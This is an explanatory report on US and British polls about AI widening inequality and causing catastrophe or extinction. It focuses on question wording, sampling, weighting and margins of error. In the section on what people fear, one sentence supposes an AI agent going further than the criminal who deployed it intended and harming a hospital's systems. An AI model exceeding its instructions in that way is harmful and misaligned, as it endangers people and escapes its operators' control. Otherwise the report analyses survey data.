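# What the public and experts think about AI, inequality and catastrophic risk

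## What do surveys about AI worries measure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that lets computers do tasks people normally do, such as writing text, making images and taking decisions. Pollsters regularly ask the public what it expects from AI, and researchers have put similar questions to the people who build and study it. People often worry that AI may enrich some and leave others behind, or that it may cause a disaster, in the worst case the end of humanity. Published figures on both worries vary a great deal. Some of the variation arises because people disagree and change their minds, but much of it comes from how pollsters word their questions and find their respondents.

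### The two worries

AI inequality is the unequal sharing of AI's gains and losses between owners and workers, between groups of workers, or between countries. Some pollsters ask about it directly. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey for ABC News and The Washington Post, 54% of Americans saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would increase economic inequality, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

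Many other polls ask about jobs instead. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll from March, found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. "Worry about jobs" can therefore refer to jobs across the country or to one's own.

Neither measures inequality. Governments could share the proceeds widely if jobs disappeared, and the gap between owners and workers could grow even if everyone stayed employed. Respondents seem to notice the difference. In the Ipsos poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 54% saw a high risk that it would increase inequality. So at least a tenth of the sample rated the risk to jobs as high but not the risk of greater inequality.

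Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. People might cause that harm by misusing AI, for instance to build weapons, or an AI system might escape human control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Pollsters ask about all of these, and a respondent can worry about one but not another. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when Quinnipiac polled again in September 2026 and made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Because respondents had to choose the larger worry, the 33% leaves out people who worry about both but more about human misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that most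 Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

### Four ways of asking

Concern questions ask people how worried they are about a named risk, usually on a four-point scale. In September, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The widely reported total of 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. People can also be concerned about a threat that "could potentially" arise without thinking it probable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred may reasonably be very concerned, given what is at stake.

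Likelihood questions ask for a probability, in words or as a percentage, and produce much lower figures. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the October Ipsos poll, a similar 33% saw a high risk of extinction. "Likely" and "high risk" are vague, so two people who agree on the odds may choose different words for them. Percentages are more exact, but respondents who have no idea may say 50% to mean they don't know. Answers also depend on whether the question is about extinction within ten years or at any point.

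Both formats present the risk to the respondent. A ranking question instead has respondents weigh AI against everything else they care about, so it measures salience. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. The same people answered both questions, so a difference in samples cannot explain the gap between 27% and 6%. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves roughly 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank AI as a top issue, so most of the voters who ranked AI highly apparently had something other than extinction in mind. The title's "don't care" overstates the result, because a voter with two choices may pick prices and health care and still care about AI.

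With an open-ended question, respondents answer in their own words and researchers sort the replies into categories afterwards. Gallup, for example, has asked Americans for decades to name the country's most important problem. Respondents aren't given a list, so they mention only worries already on their minds, and any single worry usually scores far lower than it would on a concern question. Sorting the replies also takes some judgement, because a reply such as "it will take over" could refer to jobs or to machines escaping control.

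Which of the four question formats is best depends on what you want to know. A concern question shows whether people accept that a risk deserves attention, while a ranking question is better for guessing whether it will affect their vote. A figure from one format becomes misleading when a writer uses it as though it came from another. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reads the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll as the share who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" can be a very small one, but misleading if readers think 73% expect AI to threaten humanity's survival.

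### Who answers

All these figures come from samples of a few thousand people at most, and they hold for a whole country only as far as those people resemble its population. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a population and can therefore calculate the sampling error. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how Pew, a research organisation in Washington, does this for its American Trends Panel. Pew mails letters to randomly chosen households from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household with the next birthday. Those who join take surveys from time to time, mostly online, with a telephone option.

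For its June 2026 survey Pew sampled 4,069 panel members and 3,488 responded, a rate of 86%. Most of the losses had happened long before. Only 12% of the people Pew first approached had answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited had agreed to join the panel, and 40% of the joiners were still active by June. Multiplying the four rates gives

$$0.12 \times 0.74 \times 0.40 \times 0.86 \approx 0.03,$$

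so about three in every hundred people took part in the end. Random selection stops pollsters from picking convenient respondents. It does not guarantee that the three who answer think like the 97 who do not.

Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. Suppose people without a degree make up 60% of adults but only 50% of a sample. The pollster then counts each of them 1.2 times and each graduate 0.8 times. Pew weights on age, gender, education, race, region, religion, party, voting record and several other traits. Weighting also corrects imbalances that pollsters create on purpose. *Methodology* (Park, 2026) describes a larger wave of 5,273 adults in October 2026, in which Pew interviewed extra Asian adults and extra adults under 30 to get more precise estimates for those groups, then weighted them back to their real share. Pollsters cannot weight on a trait unless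 they know how common it is in the population. If people who distrust technology refuse surveys more often than otherwise similar people, the result will understate worry about AI. Pew's weighting on how often people use the internet probably removes some of that bias, but nobody can say how much.

An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys. Its operator weights their answers afterwards in much the same way. The polling firm YouGov uses such a panel. CBS News (2026) describes a YouGov sample of 2,064 adults from May, weighted by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote, and gives a margin of error of 2.7 points. For a volunteer sample, that margin depends on the assumption that weighting has corrected for any differences between volunteers and other adults.

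The size of the error in opt-in polls depends on the question. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which a fifth of young American adults called the Holocaust a myth. On Pew's probability panel, the same question produced only 3%. Careless respondents add a few points to every option, which hardly matters for a view half the country holds but can exceed the true share who hold a rare one. Opt-in results therefore deserve more suspicion on extreme answers, such as near-certainty of extinction, than on the general mood. On the general mood, YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative, 16% positive and 27% equally both, well within the range of that year's probability surveys.

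### Five surveys and the middle answer

Roser's article, published by Our World in Data on November 16, 2026, compares five US surveys of general attitudes to AI. All five use probability samples and publish their full wording. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It swapped the order of the first two options between respondents so that neither gained from coming first. For *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup and Bentley University asked respondents to weigh AI's harm against its good, and also allowed "equal amounts". The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the country over ten years in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac's March poll and the October poll for ABC News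 had no middle answer.

| Survey (2026) | Adults | Subject | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | Harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
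| ABC News, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

The negative share ranges from 39% to 57% and the positive share from 9% to 42%, but negative views outnumber positive ones in every row. This is Roser's main conclusion, and it looks well supported for AI in general.

The size of the lead is much less certain. Among respondents who neither took the middle answer nor had no opinion, negative views make up 85% in Pew's survey, 81% in Gallup's and 68% in Annenberg's. In the two surveys without a middle answer, the figures are 62% and 58%. The most likely explanation is that many mild optimists choose "equally both" when it is offered and the positive answer when it isn't. If so, Pew's ratio of more than five to one overstates the imbalance, while the 57% to 42% result from a survey without a middle answer doesn't show how many people feel torn. Quinnipiac's March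 poll gives independent evidence that many do. It measured concern and excitement separately, and found that 80% of respondents were concerned and 35% were excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both.

The surveys also differ in subject, month and method (Quinnipiac telephones people, while the others mainly use online panels), so comparing them doesn't settle how much the middle answer affects the results. An experiment that offered the middle answer to a random half of one sample, then compared the two halves, would settle it.

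"No matter how you ask" is also too strong for narrower questions. In the October poll for ABC News, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Quinnipiac University found a near tie on health care in March, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about medical research in early 2026, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one.

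### When is a change a change?

In June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, in a survey of 5,023 adults by Pew Research Center (2025). A year later the share was 52%, among 3,488 adults. Two random samples from an unchanged population would rarely agree exactly, so the useful comparison is between the 2-point rise and the gap that chance alone could open up. For two independent simple random samples, with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

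$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Putting in Pew's numbers gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times0.50}{5023}+\frac{0.52\times0.48}{3488}} = 1.96\times0.0110 \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the change therefore runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 4.2. It includes zero, so the rise may be noise.

Weighting widens the interval further, because a sample is less precise than its size suggests when some respondents count for more than others. This loss is called the design effect. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67, so its 1,320 respondents give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 790, and the margin rises from 2.7 points to 3.5. Pew's published margins already allow for weighting. They are 1.8 points for 2026 and, as Mahoning Matters reported, 1.6 for 2025, which gives a margin of $\sqrt{1.6^2+1.8^2}\approx2.4$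 points for the change between the two years. Rounding adds some doubt too, since figures reported as "50%" and "52%" could be one to three points apart.

Other polls can help show whether a change in one poll is real or noise. The share expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac University's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, and from 31% to 39% in Gallup's between 2025 and 2026. Both rises are too large for sampling error to explain, given the sample sizes, so opinion probably did sour over that year, even though Pew's question alone cannot show it. Pew's series leaves little doubt that concern has risen over a longer period. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the "more concerned" share at 37% in 2021, although the 2021 question spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a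 short definition. A flat national figure can also hide changes within groups, such as the continuing rise among adults under 30.

Interviewing the same people twice measures changes in opinion more precisely. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points in Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, with an interval from a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 2.4. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, the average fall was 1.4 points, with a narrower interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. Both intervals include zero, so opinion may not have changed. Opposition to new local data centres, however, rose by 11.8 points over the same months, far more than chance would explain. Most surveys of AI attitudes give only a snapshot, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026),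 which names two recurring YouGov surveys among the few exceptions.

### Who counts as an expert

A census describes a country's adults, but no census or register covers AI experts, so researchers who want expert opinion must first decide whom to count. They usually choose people who have published AI papers or spoken at conferences. This may leave out an engineer who builds large models but never publishes, and an economist who studies automation may be an expert on wages but not on loss of control. A margin of error can describe how well respondents represent the people on the list, but only if those who reply resemble those who don't, a serious concern when response rates are low. It doesn't measure how well the list represents experts in general. Two expert surveys may therefore disagree only because they approached different people.

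## How worried is the public about an AI catastrophe?

Depending on the question, between 27% and 73% of Americans polled since late 2025 have said they fear or expect an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Very few of them treat it as a political priority.

### From 27% to 73%

The highest figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, in which 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. In mid-September, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, in a poll for the news outlet Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26%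 moderate. These add up to 63%, as in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), though some outlets rounded the total up to two-thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports on an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control. In a spring 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would bring about the end of humanity. The lowest overall figure comes from The Argument's poll, in which 27% of registered voters told Jain and colleagues that extinction was likely.

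| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
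| Politico/Public First | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Released September 30, 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

In October 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,273 adults whether AI will cause major harm to humans (Park 2026, *Appendix*). This sets a lower threshold than the five questions above because major harm includes disasters that nearly everyone survives, so the answers aren't directly comparable.

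### Wording or timing?

In Politico's poll, the share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on which answers count as fear. It is 17% if only "almost certain" counts, 37% if "significant" is added, and 63% if "moderate" is added too. The same people gave all these answers over the same three days, so timing and sampling explain none of the 46-point range.

The answer scale probably explains more of the gap between Yahoo's 53% and The Argument's 27% than timing does. The Argument asked seven months later, and general opinion of AI was souring over that period, so its figure should have been higher. A likelihood question doesn't always produce a much lower figure than a concern question, partly because "somewhat likely" is an easy option to choose. When YouGov offered that option in April 2023, 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 46% were at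 least somewhat concerned about it. The Argument reserves its full results for paying subscribers, so outsiders can't easily judge how much its own answer options contributed.

Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked about concern on a four-point scale, yet their totals differ by 28 points. Part of the gap comes from people without an opinion, since 18% chose YouGov's "not sure" option, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving these people out raises YouGov's share to 45 out of 83, or 54%, and Quinnipiac's to 73 out of 98, or 74%, which still leaves a gap of 20 points. The most obvious possible reason is the wording, because Quinnipiac asked about a threat that AI "could potentially" pose and YouGov about an end that it "will cause". But YouGov also used a web panel and Quinnipiac the telephone, and some people may admit to more worry, or less, when talking to an interviewer.

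When the wording stays the same, the share of people concerned about AI ending the human race has varied by about ten points over three years. YouGov found 46% concerned in early April 2023, in a poll of 20,810 adults. The share was 36% among 1,110 adults in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and 45% in the spring of 2026. Moving the cut-off in Politico's poll changes the result by more than four times as much. Wording probably explains most of the spread between 27% and 73%, although nobody has tested all these questions on one sample.

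YouGov tested whether earlier questions were priming people. Its large 2023 poll had first asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in development, quoting fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism, YouGov surveyed another 1,000 citizens within days. It left out the intelligence question, moved the pause question later, listed eight other threats alongside AI and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, but the share concerned was again 46%. YouGov made all the changes at once, so the effects of two of them could have cancelled out, but the surrounding questions don't seem to explain the result.

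### What people fear

When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers from AI, 52% chose human misuse and 33% chose autonomous AI agents (AI systems that act on their own). Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. Of those who chose one of the two, 39% chose agents. The two dangers can overlap, as when a criminal sets an agent loose on a hospital's computers and it goes further than the criminal intended.

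Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports an earlier poll, from September 2025, in which a majority also expected that AI could be misused: 63% of 2,000 adults believed people could use it dangerously in the next few years, 17% did not and 20% were unsure. But the question gave two examples, making weapons of mass destruction and blackmailing users, so a respondent who expected only blackmail would still say yes. Demand Progress is also an advocacy group, and a yes-or-no question that lists dangers invites agreement. The 63% is better evidence that people expect some kind of misuse than that they expect a catastrophe.

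In a more detailed 2026 survey, YouGov showed each respondent ten of fifteen possible results of AI and asked how concerned they were about each. It then asked everyone separately about the end of the human race.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
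| Manipulation of human behaviour | 53% | 80% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Help for criminal activities | 39% | 69% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Of the fifteen items, people worried least about the reinforcement of society's biases, but 37% were still very concerned about it, twice the share for extinction. People do worry about losing control, but mostly in ways much less extreme than machines killing everyone. Four in five were concerned about humans having less oversight of decisions. On decisions about deadly force, 53% would trust the military's leaders more than its AI systems, while only 3% would trust the AI systems more.

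Many respondents also accept the premises behind the extreme scenario. In the same survey, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or probably would be. In Yahoo's poll, 63% expected AI to become too advanced to control and 53% expected it to destroy humanity. At least a tenth of the sample therefore expected a loss of control without expecting destruction, and many researchers also think an uncontrolled AI would not necessarily be lethal.

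### AI beside war, climate and disease

Nuclear war is the extinction threat that worries Americans most. In April 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about each of nine possible causes of extinction, including nuclear war and AI. In August 2025, it asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three causes as the most likely from a list that again included both (YouGov, 2025).

| Cause of extinction | Concerned, April 2023 | Among the three likeliest, August 2025 |
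|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI (in 2025, "robots / artificial intelligence") | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

AI came fifth in both surveys, but its 2025 result is much weaker. (World war was a separate item in 2023 and tied with nuclear weapons.) In 2023, people could express concern about all nine causes, and one in ten did. In 2025, when they could choose only three, AI was level with volcanoes and tsunamis, which 15% picked, and fell behind asteroids.

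Concern and likelihood also produce different rankings. AI ranked near the bottom of the 2023 list for likelihood, at 44%, just above a worldwide inability to have children and an alien invasion. An act of God scored 62% on likelihood but only 42% on concern, presumably because some believers expect such an end without dreading it. AI, by contrast, ranked higher for concern than for likelihood, which fits the view that extinction from AI is improbable but too serious to dismiss. Some of the fall between the two surveys could reflect real change, since concern about AI was also lower in late 2024, but the questions are too different to say how much.

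### Worry without priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, while 25% said AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. Roughly 7% of voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue (about 2 of every 27), compared with 5% of other voters (about 4 of every 73). With rounding, the two rates could be equal. Voters who believe AI will probably end humanity are apparently hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

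Some respondents may not have thought much about extinction, and may choose "likely" or "somewhat concerned" to express a general unease about AI. Some of YouGov's results support this. In 2023 it asked about the end of the human race before naming any causes, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked the same people about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. So at least 23% of the sample worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity after saying that they didn't worry about humanity ending. YouGov calls this a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more probable than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause may also remind people of a danger they do take seriously. In 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found a smaller mismatch, with 41% concerned that "a technology" would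 end the human race and 45% concerned when asked about AI alone, though chance could explain that gap.

General unease would also explain why so many people worry about survival. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about AI in general in March 2026, only seven points more than the share concerned about human survival in September. Fewer people describe themselves as frightened. When YouGov asked in the spring how people felt about advances in AI, letting them choose several words, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% "scared". Politico's question was about the size of the risk, so it did not measure whether people felt "terrified", the word Landymore used.

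People who are sure that disaster is coming may also be fatalistic and see no point in voting on it. Landymore sees fatalism in the 17% who answered "almost certain", but careless respondents may have inflated the share giving such an extreme answer. Also, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, which people who had given up would have little reason to care about.

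The expected timing of extinction explains more. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, from any cause, but only 18% thought so about the next ten years. Someone who expects extinction in a few centuries has no strong reason to vote on it this year. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, make the related argument that the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. They point out that voters in their poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This is suggestive, but it concerns jobs, and worry about extinction may not follow the same pattern.

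The simplest explanation is that voters have more pressing needs, and a voter with only two choices has to leave out nearly everything. People can hold a grim belief for years without changing how they vote. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a parallel with climate change. A survey had found that over half of young people thought humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties saw no great surge in support.

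Everyday use of AI doesn't show that the belief is insincere either. SmarterArticles emphasizes that 85% of chatbot users in Yahoo's poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, while most of the sample thought AI likely to destroy humanity. But a person who stopped using chatbots would lose a useful tool without noticeably changing the chance of extinction. People who worry about climate change still drive to work for much the same reason.

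Shallow answers, distance and competing needs probably all contribute, and The Argument's poll can't show how much each matters. If the answers are shallow, worry could fade as AI becomes familiar, but if people leave AI off the list because the danger seems distant, a visible disaster could push it up quickly. Jain compares the situation with abortion in the United States. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, ending the constitutional right to abortion, polls gave little hint of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. This is only one precedent, and Jain also says that nobody yet knows the political implications of worry about AI.

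### Did the September 2026 warnings move opinion?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and wrote that neither it nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles recounts that a senior safety researcher then estimated a greater than one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. According to Landymore, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call.

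Many people took such warnings seriously. In Politico's poll, which began five days after the resignation, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet in a Quinnipiac poll later that month, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Perhaps people find a warning more credible when it seems to go against the speaker's interests.

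People may believe the warnings without having changed their minds because of them, and there is no earlier figure to compare with Politico's 63%. Some of the rise in negative opinion also came too early for the warnings to have caused it. Gallup (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good had already risen eight points by May, which only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%. Concern about extinction fell and recovered in much the same way, and by the spring of 2026 both measures were within a point of their levels three years earlier.

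Quinnipiac's question about harm and good in day-to-day life offers the closest comparison on either side of the warnings. In March 55% expected more harm, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, as Briefly's *30% of Americans worry that AI will make their jobs obsolete* reports. In September the share was 53%. If the September sample was about as large, the margin on the change is

$$\sqrt{3.3^2+3.3^2}\approx4.7$$

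points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The warnings evidently didn't cause a large jump in general pessimism. They could still have changed views on extinction, because a person may expect AI to be harmless in daily life and dangerous in the long run.

Pew's surveys on the speed of AI development are closer to the subject of the warnings. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a February survey. That month, 63% of 5,119 adults said AI was advancing too fast, according to AInauten's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026). Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that this worry had grown by mid-October. But only the last five weeks of the eight months between the two surveys came after Coxon's resignation. The sharpest increases that Pew highlights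 were in worry about the environment and schools, which the warnings were not about.

Only YouGov's series measures worry about extinction itself. Nationally, 45% of people were concerned in the spring of 2026. Later that year, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and almost no change among conservatives. Since the national figure had barely moved between 2023 and the spring, either liberals became more worried after that, or their worry had already risen while other people's fell. A rise after the spring could be an effect of the warnings, but it could equally be an effect of anything else that happened over the summer. So far the polls rule out a large shift in general attitudes to AI that September, but they don't show whether the warnings made more people fear extinction.

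## How worried is the public that AI will widen inequality?

In 2026, between half and two-thirds of people polled in the United States and Britain expected AI's gains to go mostly to those at the top, or doubted that everyone would share in them. Only 6% or 7% chose the opposite outcome when a question offered it. These polls are better evidence of what people expect than of how worried they are, because pollsters have seldom asked how much the prospect troubles them.

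### Owners and workers

In June 2026, the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative had Ipsos ask American workers who would benefit from the widespread use of AI at work. Groundwork's *AI at Work* (2026), published on August 3, leads with the 51% who thought the benefits would go only or mostly to business owners and executives. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) gives all the answers.

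| Who will benefit from AI at work | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Only business owners and executives | 16% |
| Mostly business owners and executives | 35% |
| Owners, executives and workers equally | 27% |
| Mostly workers | 5% |
| Only workers | 1% |
| No one | 14% |
| Skipped the question | 3% |

Ipsos interviewed 1,533 people aged 18 to 75 who had a job or wanted one, so the poll leaves out most pensioners. Groundwork's politics are little reason to doubt the 51%, because Ipsos drew the sample from a probability panel and offered balanced answer choices. Ipsos also asked the same people about layoffs, pay and the cost of living, and if those questions came first, they may have made respondents more pessimistic.

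More than two-thirds of the 51% chose "mostly" over "only", which allows for workers to gain something too. Groundwork writes that workers expect AI "to deepen existing levels of inequality", but Ipsos didn't ask that. This is a fair inference about the 51%, since owners and executives are richer on average than the people who work for them, but it doesn't fit the 27% who expect equal benefits or the 14% who expect none. The category of owners and executives is also very broad, since it includes both the owner of a corner shop and the head of a bank.

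### Gains for everyone

In a poll for The Economist on May 9–11, YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens how likely it was that AI would "create economic gains that benefit everyone". In total, 64% said it was unlikely, with 39% saying very unlikely and 24% slightly unlikely (the figures don't sum because of rounding). Another 28% said somewhat likely and 8% very likely.

That 64% does not measure how many people expect more inequality, because the question asked about "everyone". A person who thinks nine in ten people will gain could reasonably answer "unlikely", and so could a person who expects no gains at all. The scale is also slightly unbalanced. "Slightly unlikely" is milder than "somewhat likely", so it may have attracted people who were undecided. The 39% who said "very unlikely" are a safer measure of firm doubt.

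The same poll gives some indication of whether the doubt troubles people. According to YouGov (2026), 69% of those who thought shared gains unlikely were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. Since 51% of the whole sample were pessimistic, the rate among those who thought shared gains likely must have been about

$$\frac{0.51-0.64\times0.69}{0.36}\approx0.19,$$

or 19%, which is 50 points lower. Worry about jobs goes with pessimism less closely. Of those who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their family depends on, 74% were pessimistic, against 35% of those who weren't worried at all, a gap of 39 points between the two ends of the scale. People who doubt that the gains will reach everyone do seem to be gloomy about AI, but the doubt may not be the cause. The question asks about gains as well as sharing, and anyone who expects AI to go badly will doubt both.

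### Fewer jobs and a wider gap

Job loss is the most obvious way AI could leave workers behind, and more Americans now expect it. In June 2026, 71% told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10% and the share unsure fell from 16% to 14%. On balance, then, the rise came from people who had been neutral or undecided. If the 2024 survey was about as precise as the 2026 one, the margin of error on the change is roughly 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the seven-point rise.

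In 2026, 79% told Gallup they expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. This is higher than Pew's figure for the next twenty years, most likely because Pew let people answer "not sure". Among those who gave Pew a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs.

But job losses and inequality don't always rise together. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and AI raises output to 120. If nobody loses a job but total pay stays at 60, owners also receive 60, and the workers' share falls from 60% to 50%. If instead a tenth of jobs disappear as people retire, and total pay rises to 72, workers still receive 60% of output. The effect on inequality among workers depends on which jobs disappear. Losing well-paid office jobs could narrow the gap between graduates and manual workers. GovAI's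 *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* notes that economists have generally worried less than the public about drastic job losses in the near future, but often share the public's concern about incomes.

Many Americans appear to expect AI to bring growth without jobs, the combination most likely to favour owners. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of more than 7,300 adults that Axios and the research firm CivicScience ran in October. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would lead to faster economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs.

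Net scores hide how many people hold both views, but they do set a minimum. Count each positive answer as 1, each neutral one as 0 and each negative one as −1. The average is then 0.10 for growth and −0.304 for jobs, a difference of 0.404. Nobody's two answers can differ by more than 2, so at least

$$\frac{0.404}{2}\approx0.20$$

of respondents, or one in five, must have been more hopeful about growth than about jobs, provided the same people answered both questions. Berkowitz takes the results as a gap between what AI will do collectively and what it will do to individuals. Yet both questions are about the whole economy. The contrast is between output and employment, which is closer to a contrast between owners and workers.

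### Rich and poor countries

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 51% of the 3,488 respondents to the same June survey thought AI would increase the gap between rich and poor countries, 7% thought it would decrease it, 16% expected little difference and 25% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 69% expected a wider gap. Democrats and graduates were the most likely to expect this.

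More people were unsure about AI's effect on the gap between rich and poor countries than about its effect on jobs (25% against 14%), which is unsurprising, because most Americans have little reason to think about how AI will affect Kenya or Bangladesh. Those who expect a wider gap don't necessarily worry about it. In the same survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and some of them may see a widening gap as a necessary downside of staying ahead, or even as a sign of success. Americans are also on the richer side of the gap, but pessimism isn't confined to them. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and economic inequality from a 37-country survey.

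### The British public and its employers

For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling firm Opinium surveyed four groups between April 16 and 29: 2,000 members of the British public aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students, and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten employees.

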